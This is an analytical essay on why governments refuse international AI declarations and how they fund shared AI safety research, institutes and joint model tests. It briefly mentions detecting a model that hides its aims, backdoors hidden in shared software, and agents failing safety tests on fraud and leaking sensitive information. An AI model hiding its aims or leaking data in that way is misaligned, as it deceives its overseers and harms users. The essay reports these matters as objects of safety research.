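Of the three fears, hardening fits this speech best. Vance described American companies that already had to follow foreign rules. Two weeks earlier, McBride and Thierer had written that the Paris summit was intended to start advancing more binding requirements. A government that believed this could have seen a mild declaration as a first step toward such requirements. Yet refusing to sign gave American companies little protection, since the EU can regulate them in its own market whatever the United States signs. One-sided restraint fits less well, because China had signed and the declaration set no limit that either country could secretly break. Vance also did not object to being drawn into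 a partner's dispute. He wanted to partner with other countries under rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it.

Britain's stated reasons count against entrapment as an explanation for its refusal to sign. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question in the House of Lords, wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration, and repeated its complaint that the text did too little on global governance and national security. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. A government that feared entrapment in any of the three senses would be more likely to complain that a text demanded too much than that it did too little.

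That may not have been the whole reason. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, a Downing Street spokesperson also said at the time that the text did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security". "Opportunity" suggests an economic objection, which Twycross did not mention in the explanation given five months later.

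Britain may also have wanted to avoid annoying Washington. In Snyder's terms, this would be a fear of abandonment, which leads a weaker partner to stay close to a stronger one to keep its support. The timing is consistent with this, since President Trump had just decided on steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect Britain, and the British government was not expected to retaliate immediately. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal as a sign that Britain would keep "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, observes that the government had promised AI regulation but concentrated instead on securing American investment.

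Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. Its later conduct gives the denial some support, since Britain signed a declaration on military AI in February 2026 that the United States refused to sign. But relations between Washington and its European allies had deteriorated by then, so Britain may have had less to gain from aligning with the United States.

### Spain and New Delhi, February 2026

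That declaration came from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, put the number at 40. The text contains 20 non-binding principles. Signatories affirm human responsibility over AI-powered weapons and support clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. They share information on national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

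The United States and China both declined to join the declaration, and Waldersee reports no explanation from either. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry account in which the head of China's delegation presented a concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and urged prudence. That position does not obviously conflict with the declaration.

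Others at the summit did offer explanations for the low number of signatures. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma": they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. This is the fear of one-sided restraint, but the Netherlands signed anyway. A government can therefore have this fear and still sign, especially when the limits are loose.

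Several attendees also told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about future ties, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Of all the evidence, this comes closest to Snyder's dilemma, but the hesitant governments may have worried less about being drawn into a partner's dispute than about offending the United States. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were also uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text was non-binding. They may have expected the text to become binding later, or may just have disliked the policies.

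Earlier summits in the series make it possible to compare how the two powers behaved over time.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Signed | Refused |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 40 | Refused | Refused |

Between 2024 and 2026 the text became more concrete, but the United States also changed presidents, so either change could explain its refusal. The more concrete wording cannot be the whole explanation for China's refusal, because China had already refused the modest text of 2024. The table is also evidence against the fear of hardening, since both countries signed at The Hague, later refused to sign, and suffered no obvious consequences for refusing.

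The text also left out a call for a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A commission set up through the earlier summits had recommended such an agreement, and including it might have been contentious. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The United States and China still refused to sign, although Britain and France, which also have nuclear weapons, did.

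Two weeks later, both powers endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including Britain and Russia, along with the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the total at 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts it at 91.

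The declaration required almost nothing of its endorsers. They "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources, a platform for sharing successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions, and principles for retraining workers, all of them voluntary. They also recognise a voluntary collection of tools and tests for trustworthy AI, and the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. The declaration does not commit governments to test models, publish results or restrict developers, and it includes a promise to respect national sovereignty.

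The American and Chinese signatures show that neither government refuses every multilateral AI text. Legal form cannot explain why both signed the New Delhi declaration but not the Spanish principles, since neither text was binding, but content might. The Spanish principles described how armed forces should behave, while the New Delhi declaration left governments free to carry on as before. A government that feared informal commitments would harden could endorse the declaration because it contained little that could harden. But a government that doubted the risks, or wanted to shield its companies, could endorse it just as easily. The declaration also omits the words "safety", "sustainable" and "inclusive", the last two of which the United States had reportedly objected to in Paris.

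### The "globalist scheme" speech

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He was stating a policy, not turning down a finished text. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the same day for a multilateral framework with independent oversight to manage AI risks. Shortly before, more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

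Trump gave several reasons in and around the speech. One was sovereignty. Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026) quotes the line "There is no global government" and a promise of no global taxes. Another was disbelief. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, which he dismisses. He also appealed to competition, having posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the day before, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. Finally, he had vowed to prevent the industry's "destruction", as Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'* notes.

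None of this concerns a partner's dispute. The remarks about winning come closer to the fear of one-sided restraint, but a government with that fear should accept a limit that reliably held its rival too. Trump did not say he would accept one, and said instead that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". His attack on a global scheme of control could reflect a fear that loose cooperation would become binding rules, but he seemed to object to control in any form.

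He acknowledged some risk, telling the assembly that "we have to be careful" with the technology and that the United States would watch it closely. The United States was also discussing a communication channel on AI concerns with China that week. He therefore rejected international control, but not all contact between governments.

### Weighing the other explanations

The wish to keep a lead in AI explains the United States' refusals better than those of other countries. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain AI companies through international agreements, because it hosts many of the largest ones and can regulate them at home. This reasoning is strongest for treaties that limit what developers may build. It is weaker for the Paris declaration, which contained no such limits and could threaten the American lead only if it later developed into binding rules.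 It does not explain the refusals by Britain, which has no comparable lead, or by China in 2024 and 2026.

Industry interests also fit the American position in Paris. Vance spoke at length about the cost of regulation to technology companies, and Chatham House notes that companies have commercial reasons to resist transparency rules and limits on capability. By September 2026 this explanation was more complicated. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were heading to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had just rejected. Trump was not simply repeating what the heads of two leading developers wanted, but he may have been protecting the industry as he understood it, or other parts of it, such as chipmakers and investors.

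Evidence from outside AI supports ideology as an explanation. The United States under Trump has twice left the Paris climate agreement, and Chatham House lists human rights bodies and the World Health Organization among its other withdrawals. Hostility to international institutions can explain those decisions, but a wish to stay ahead in AI cannot. Ideology would also explain why the word "inclusive" mattered in a text with no legal force. It does not explain why the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, unless that text's mention of sovereignty and softer vocabulary made it acceptable.

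Domestic politics is hard to separate from ideology, because a new government usually has both new beliefs and new supporters to please. Domestic politics could explain why the United States signed the military text in 2024 and refused its successor in 2026. It may also have influenced Britain's decision, since Downing Street emphasised "opportunity" and a domestic trade body approved. But no official has given domestic politics as a reason, and few would be likely to.

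A government that does not believe in the risk sees nothing to gain from a rival's restraint and no reason to restrain itself. Trump's UN speech fits this fairly well, as does the opening of Vance's speech, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. But the American government still pays for a body that tests advanced models, which would be odd if it thought there was nothing to find. Disbelief does not fit Britain at all, since the British government was spending far more on such testing when it refused to sign in Paris.

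Doubts about whether compliance can be checked are a serious objection to a binding treaty. Chatham House says China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. But neither the Paris declaration nor the Spanish principles provided for inspections, so these doubts could explain refusals to sign them only indirectly, if a government expected the text to lead to a treaty it could not verify.

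On this evidence, entrapment in Snyder's sense played at most a minor part, and only among the governments that hesitated in Spain. Concern about one-sided restraint is a plausible reason for the American and Chinese refusals there, since the text was about weapons, but neither government has confirmed it. Concern about hardening may have influenced the United States in Paris. Trump's own words directly support ideology, the American lead and disbelief as explanations for the UN speech. Britain's refusal in Paris is the hardest to explain, although its stated complaint that the text was too weak is difficult to reconcile with fear of entrapment.

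Several of these explanations predict the same refusals, so counting who signed will not show which is correct. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish them.

| Explanation | Refusal it fits best | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A partner's policy or dispute | Some hesitant states in Spain | Officials name a dispute they feared joining |
| One-sided restraint | United States and China in Spain | The government signs once its rival does, or once it can check on the rival |
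| Hardening | United States in Paris | The government asks for a disclaimer or looser wording, and signs if it gets them |
| Keeping a lead | UN speech | The government accepts safety duties but rejects anything that slows development |
| Industry interests | United States in Paris | Its position changes when the largest companies change theirs |
| Ideology | UN speech | It refuses similar texts in fields where it has no lead to protect |
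| Domestic politics | United States in Spain | Its position changes after an election although the text does not |
| Disbelief in the risk | UN speech | It also stops paying for safety work at home |
| Doubts about checking | None directly | It accepts binding terms after methods of checking improve |

Negotiating drafts would probably be the most useful evidence. If American officials in Paris tried to add a statement that the text could not serve as a basis for future rules, they were probably worried that it would later harden into binding ones. If they asked only to delete "inclusive" and "sustainable", ideology would be the better explanation. If they proposed no changes, they may have seen nothing in the declaration worth signing.

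## Why governments pay for shared safety work they will not bind themselves to

Britain and the United States were already paying for government bodies that test advanced AI models when they refused to sign the Paris declaration. These decisions were not necessarily inconsistent, because a research budget costs money now but does not restrict a government's future choices the way a binding promise does.

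A government that funds shared safety work can stop paying. Parliaments usually approve research money for one or a few years at a time, and other states normally have no legal grounds to object if they cut it. Paying for tests also does not limit the government's own AI programme. In return, the government gets findings it can use, staff who understand the technology, and some say over the methods that other countries adopt.

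Restraint can be harder to undo than spending on research. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, argues that states may worry that costly policy changes will weaken their fallback position, and that this uncertainty makes deep cooperation harder. A country that paused AI training for a year might find its rival ahead when they negotiated the next agreement, whereas if it had funded a year of research on how models fail, it would have lost only the money.

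### Research that costs 10 and restraint that costs 10

Suppose a research project costs a state 10 and brings it benefits worth 12, perhaps by exposing dangerous flaws in models that its own ministries use. The state gains 2 even if its rival keeps racing. Now suppose the state could instead hold back its AI development, losing 10 in income and military advantage. This would bring a lower risk of catastrophe, also worth 12, but only if the rival held back too.

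| The state's choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the research | +2 | +2 |
| Restrain its own development | +2 | −10 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival will hold back, the state's expected payoff from restraint is 12*q* − 10. It should therefore restrain itself only if *q* is at least five sixths, or about 83 percent. A binding promise that others can check might raise *q* that far, but the research does not require one.

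Even certainty about the rival may not be enough if the state would gain more than 2 by racing alone.

The rival may want the same research project. If the rival pays for it and publishes the results, the state gets the full 12 without paying, so each may wait for the other to pay. Some worthwhile projects will also go unfunded unless states agree on how to split the cost. A project that costs 10 and brings 5 to each of three states is worth 15 in total, but no state would pay for it alone.

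### Which safety tasks one country can do alone

A published safety method is a public good because it is hard to stop others from using it, and their use leaves no less of it for anyone else. Economists classify public goods by how individual efforts combine, following a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer.

For some goods, only the best single effort counts. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its aims, everyone can use the method, even if attempts elsewhere fail. One willing funder is enough, though backing several teams may be wise when nobody knows which approach will work.

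Other goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Testers in different countries find different flaws in a model, and each incident report adds to what everyone knows about accidents. A country can contribute usefully without a promise from anyone else, but it can also leave the work to others.

The weakest effort also decides the result for some shared goods. If several developers hold equally capable models, a thief needs to steal only the least protected one, so further spending by the most careful developer adds little security. Limits on dangerous development often work the same way, because a single developer that ignores them may cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. A rich country can pay to improve security elsewhere, but the recipient has to accept the help and maintain the standard. Promises matter most for these tasks, where money is least able to replace them.

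### Why large countries tend to overpay

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) predicted that states would provide too little of a shared good, and that the larger members of a group would pay more than their share. Each state considers only what the good is worth to itself. A large state has more at stake, so it keeps paying after smaller ones have stopped.

They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. To add some numbers, suppose Big would buy 100 units of defence on its own and Little would buy 30. Once allied, each benefits from whatever the other buys. If they kept buying 130 units between them, the last unit would be worth less to either country than it cost, so both would cut back. Little has no reason to buy anything when more than 30 units are available. Big keeps buying until the total reaches 100, so it ends up paying for all of it.

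This simple version ignores the money that free protection saves Little, some of which Little might spend on defence. Allowing for that makes the outcome less extreme, but Big still overpays.

The NATO figures for 1964 mostly fitted the prediction. The United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, against 3.7 percent in Belgium, 3.3 percent in Denmark and 1.7 percent in Luxembourg, although the European members were nearer the likely front line. Portugal, which had one of the smallest economies in the alliance, was an exception at 7.7 percent. Zeckhauser later attributed this to Portugal's colonies, which gave its armed forces an additional purpose that its allies did not share.

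The prediction fits AI safety less well. The British institute has about eight times the budget of its American equivalent, although the American economy is roughly eight times the size of the British one. However, Olson and Zeckhauser define a "larger" member as one that places a higher absolute value on the shared good, which need not be the richer one. The British government may value public testing more. It may also gain something for itself, as Portugal did, such as expertise and a reputation that attracts researchers. Institute budgets also leave out what American companies spend on safety, some of which benefits other countries too.

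Free-riding can decrease in an emergency. During the Second World War, Britain did not reduce its own effort as American mobilisation added to Allied strength. Olson and Zeckhauser explain that in all-out war a country may put everything it saves through its allies' contributions back into defence. Smaller countries might likewise contribute more to AI safety if they saw the danger as urgent.

### Why the country that starts the work may pay most

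The initiator of a joint project may overpay even if it is not the largest participant, as Fang and Ramsay (2010) model in *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances*. They call an alliance "nonbinding" if nobody can force its members to act through it, so the term covers even NATO, which rests on a treaty.

In the model, one country proposes an action to an ally. The action is worth 1 to each country that takes part but costs more than 1, so neither would pay for it alone. The ally offers a contribution. The first country can accept it, wait for another offer, or pay to look for a partner outside the alliance without knowing how much that partner will offer.

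If looking elsewhere is expensive, the ally can offer the bare minimum. As it gets cheaper, the ally has to offer more to keep the initiator from looking. The table shows this for an action that costs 1.4, assuming the countries lose little from delay.

| Cost of looking elsewhere | Ally pays | Initiator pays | Initiator's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
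| 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

When the search cost falls below about 0.03, the ally no longer finds it worthwhile to prevent the search. It offers less than the initiator wants and risks the initiator finding a better partner. The alliance may then break down.

Fang and Ramsay use the model to explain cases that do not fit Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. In 1914, Russia spent 6.3 percent of its national income on arms, while Britain, its richer partner, spent 3.4 percent. In the opposing alliance, Austria-Hungary spent 6.1 percent and Germany 4.6 percent. In the 1970s, better relations with the Soviet Union and China gave the United States more freedom to work outside NATO. Its NATO allies increased their spending during this time, even as American spending on the alliance fell.

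The model seems less necessary to explain the 1990s. Between 1990 and 1998, the other NATO members cut defence spending as a share of national output by 31.4 percent. Fang and Ramsay connect this to coalitions outside the alliance becoming easier to form, but the end of the Soviet threat is a simpler explanation. They reply that a lower threat should have reduced allied spending in the 1970s too, and it did not.

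Britain's spending on AI safety fits Fang and Ramsay's model better than it fits a theory based on economic size. Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and founded its institute that year, so it was an initiator in much the sense they intend. But their model assumes that only participants share the benefit, and a country can read a published test method without joining anything. The initiator therefore has less leverage over partners that do not pay.

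### Arms instead of alliances

Research on military aid offers the closest theory of how governments choose between paying and promising. In *To Arm or to Ally?*, Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016) examine when a great power gives a weaker state weapons, a defence treaty, both or neither. In 2015, the United States' 32 treaty allies received only 2 percent of its military financing for foreign governments, while five countries without a defence treaty, led by Israel, received more than 90 percent.

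A patron can send arms quickly and change the amount later. It pays for them up front, whereas the burden of a treaty falls mainly in the future, when the patron must either fight or damage its reputation by refusing. This makes arms one way to manage Snyder's alliance dilemma. Arms still carry risk, since an enemy may blame the patron for how the recipient uses them.

In the theory, the patron first decides whether to offer a treaty, based on how far it and the weaker state face the same threat. It then decides whether to send substantial arms, based on whether the weaker state can already deter its main enemy and win if deterrence fails.

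| | Weaker state needs military help | Weaker state is strong enough |
|---|---|---|
| Security interests largely shared | Treaty and arms | Treaty without substantial arms |
| Security interests partly shared | Arms without an unconditional treaty | Neither |

Taiwan moved from the first of these combinations to arms without a treaty. In 1954, Taiwan and the United States, which both saw communist China as a serious threat, signed a defence treaty. American officials feared that Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, would draw them into a war to retake the mainland, so they insisted on a secret provision limiting American help to Taiwan's defence. They later refused to supply bombers and landing craft suited to an invasion.

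President Nixon then sought China's help against the Soviet Union, so American and Taiwanese interests diverged. Planned American military assistance to Taiwan still grew from $56 million in 1972 to $125 million in 1976. The United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. It kept supplying arms, and a 1979 law provided for more defensive weapons but left the president and Congress to decide how to respond to an attack on Taiwan.

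Israel asked President Kennedy in 1963 for a security pact or weapons equal to those of its Arab neighbours. Kennedy refused the pact and supplied only defensive missiles, because his government thought Israel could already defend itself and did not want to damage relations with Arab states. After the 1967 war, the Soviet Union sent more weapons and advisers to Israel's enemies. The United States agreed to sell Israel advanced Phantom fighters, and in 1970 Nixon approved a further arms package worth $90 million, but Israel still did not get a treaty.

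Both histories rely on declassified records, which may not reveal every motive. McKoy (2017), in *Article Review 72*, observes that officials may not write down domestic political reasons, or may not notice that these reasons colour their view of a threat. He points out that the United States knew of the split between China and the Soviet Union years before Nixon acted on it, and thinks opposition to the Vietnam War helped change American policy. Neither case includes a treaty without substantial arms, so they do not test that part of the theory.

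Paying for AI safety resembles supplying arms in some ways. In both cases, a government spends money up front, can adjust the amount, and shows some commitment without promising what it will do in a crisis. But a government supplying arms can choose who gets which weapons. The United States, for example, could refuse to supply Taiwan with landing craft. A government that publishes a safety method cannot choose who uses it, and may want its rivals to use it. The theory also assumes a weaker state with an enemy to deter, while the danger from AI may come from an accident at one of the funder's own companies. The theory is therefore better at explaining why governments like flexible support than at predicting which of them will fund AI safety.

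Funding can also bring influence. Blankenship (2024) describes how allies that carry more of the defence burden may ignore American preferences more often. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* adds that a patron therefore tries to save money without making its allies independent enough to leave. A government that pays for safety tests others rely on may similarly influence what those tests measure. It would lose some of that influence if other countries built good institutes of their own, even though shared safety would improve.

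### Landmines, nuclear tests and weapon locks

Outside AI, the United States has often paid for safety work connected to a treaty it would not accept. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined, largely because it wanted to keep the option of using mines in Korea. Yet DSCA's *To Walk the Earth in Safety* (2023) calls the United States the world's largest financial supporter of conventional weapons destruction and puts its spending at more than $4.6 billion between 1993 and April 2023. That total covers the disposal of other weapons as well as mine clearance.

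Paying to clear mines that others had laid did not restrict American forces. In November 2024, the United States approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which the treaty would have forbidden. The funding was also easy to interrupt. In January 2025, the Trump administration suspended clearance programmes as part of a general pause in foreign aid.

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty has not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several have refused. A body in Vienna has nevertheless built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detect explosions through seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles. The United States has long been the body's largest funder, paying more than a fifth of its regular budget, or roughly $30 million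 a year in the early 2020s.

American intelligence agencies have their own sensors, but the network gives them additional data, including from stations on foreign soil. From 2001, the Bush administration also refused to pay for preparing on-site inspections, but it continued to fund the monitoring, which was useful even without the treaty.

Governments have been more selective about sharing devices that make nuclear weapons safer. One such device is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from setting off a weapon. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) examines why the United States told the Soviet Union about these locks in the early 1960s but withheld the technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after 2001. It attributes much of the difference to how complex the technology was. The Soviet Union could benefit from learning the basic idea,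 but more advanced safety systems require engineers to work together closely, which takes trust and may expose details of weapon design.

Help with civil nuclear safety was easier. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. Such work can still stop when relations worsen. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. Experts from both countries nevertheless met at the centre in July 2026.

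AI safety methods probably also differ in how risky they are to share. A developer can publish the idea behind a test at little risk, but helping a rival protect its model weights might require each side to reveal how its own systems work, a difficulty that funding alone will not overcome.

### Whether funding takes the place of rules

A critic could object that paying for research lets governments avoid binding rules. A minister asked why companies face no limits can point to an institute and its budget, which may weaken the pressure for a law or treaty. The precedents give some support to this objection. The United States has paid for mine clearance for nearly three decades without joining the Mine Ban Treaty, and it has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty either.

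But governments may not yet have the knowledge that rules require. A limit on dangerous capabilities is hard to enforce if nobody can measure them. When the Senate debated the test ban in 1999, opponents argued that other countries could cheat without being caught. The monitoring network was then far from complete, but in 2006 it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was unusually small. In 2012, a panel of the US National Academies concluded that detection had improved greatly since the Senate vote.

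The network thus weakened one of the main objections to the treaty, although the Senate has not voted on it again. AI testing could likewise weaken objections to a future agreement if governments spend some of the money on questions it would raise, such as how to confirm that a rival has stayed within a limit. Research that only helps a country make its own models safer would still be worth funding, but it would do less to make a binding promise possible.

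## Who funds shared AI safety work, and on what terms

Governments and companies pay for shared AI safety work mainly through national safety institutes, pooled research grants and an international scientific report. The sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI, and almost no funder is obliged to keep paying or to act on the findings. Britain pays far more than the United States or Australia, and seems to have gained better access to new models as well as influence over how other countries test them.

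### The safety institutes' budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year. It also has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period. The same announcement specifies three years for the funding of a smaller institute that studies the economics of AI. If the £120 million also covers three years, it would raise the AI Security Institute's annual budget by about 60 percent.

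The budget of the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has stayed at $10 million for three years. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

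Reports of Australia's budget conflict. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* gives just under A$30 million a year for four years, then A$7.9 million a year. The first figure is almost certainly the four-year total, since the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, puts the budget at A$29.4 million over four years. That is about A$7.4 million a year, close to the later A$7.9 million. The centre compares Australia's four-year budget with around A$460 million in Britain, roughly sixteen times as much.

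### Pooled grants and a shared scientific report

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia contribute, as do OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic and investment funds.

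More than 800 applications came from 42 countries, and 60 projects won grants. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group of economists is studying which rules and incentives would keep advanced AI systems under control.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying its money does not influence how the project selects research. OpenAI may benefit anyway, because better ways to align models would improve its products.

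The Alignment Project's future is less certain than its launch implied. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. First-round grants typically run for 6 to 24 months, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), so researchers with longer plans have to find money elsewhere.

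The AI Safety Fund gives grants to independent researchers, including those who develop tests for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, announced the fund that October with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropies.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the report's interim edition of May 2024 as a collaboration among 30 countries, including the United States and China, together with the EU and the UN. A British ministry led the work. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

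| Channel | Who may use the results | What the funder must do |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | The government and the developers it tests; anyone, for published reports and open-source tools | Nothing beyond the approved budget |
| American centre | The government and developers; anyone else only if the administration allows publication | Nothing beyond the approved budget |
| Alignment Project and AI Safety Fund | Anyone, where the researchers publish | Pay the grants already awarded |
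| International AI Safety Report | Anyone | Nothing |

None of these funders has to act on a finding. When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the American centre's evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision, although the centre seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a contest for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

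### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The institutes also work together through a network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. No member has to join a test, adopt the network's methods, publish its own results or respond to anyone else's.

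The network ran its first joint test in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

The third exercise was the largest and tested AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models attempted about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who knew the languages reviewed those judgments.

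The two agents did badly, passing about 57 and 35 percent of the tests in their best languages, whereas the highest scores in an earlier exercise on conversations were about 99 percent. The comparison is rough because the exercises used different models and topics. The judging models' verdicts differed from the human reviewers' in about 23 and 28 percent of cases and were too lenient in most languages. Governments therefore still need human reviewers, and a network makes it easier to find people who can assess an agent's behaviour in Swahili, Korean or Telugu.

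Britain led the part on cyberattacks, working with Australia and the European Commission's AI Office. They ran two openly available models through existing hacking tests and varied the settings to see which ones changed the scores. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The models also ran into software faults on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their abilities. Without this kind of work, two governments could get different scores for the same model because they used different methods, and wrongly conclude that they disagree about the danger.

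The organisers wanted to improve testing methods, and they did not name the models. Withholding the names probably made cooperation easier, because no developer faced embarrassment and no government came under pressure to restrict a particular product. It also made the results less useful to anyone choosing a model.

In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers how to choose tests, how to get a model to show its full ability, and how to keep results comparable. The Canadian institute separately argued that evaluators should share as much as possible but withhold details that would help people misuse models, such as data on biological weapons or ways around safeguards.

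Signatories of the Paris Declaration of November 2026 agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. The Dutch government's list of signatories includes only four of the network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan).

### Where rivals could work together

China does not belong to the network, so its joint tests say little about what the United States and China could do together. Bucknall and colleagues consider which technical work would be least risky for rivals to share. They ask whether cooperation could:

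- advance dangerous AI capabilities in general;
- help a rival catch up or pull ahead;
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure;
- give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these questions to four areas and judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on research on verification and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

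| Area | Why sharing may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | It checks claims about a system, such as how much computing power went into training, without improving the system | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security; a rival builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what all sides already know | States or companies push standards that favour themselves |
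| Infrastructure | General testing software reveals little about national systems | A rival uses shared computers to build harmful systems, or tampers with them |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false information need few secrets | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability also make it more capable; cyber tests reveal sensitive knowledge |

The ranking rests on the researchers' judgment rather than measurements, and it compares the risks of cooperation without estimating its benefits. It also concerns research on verification, which is easier to agree on than inspections. Two countries could jointly develop a method for checking computer use and still refuse to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

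The institutes put much of their joint effort into evaluations, one of the two areas where Bucknall and colleagues think rivals would find it harder to cooperate. That makes sense among friendly governments, but a network that wanted to include China might do better starting with incident reporting or common safety procedures. Bucknall and colleagues class the International AI Safety Report with protocols, and China's part in the interim edition supports their view that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols than on evaluations.

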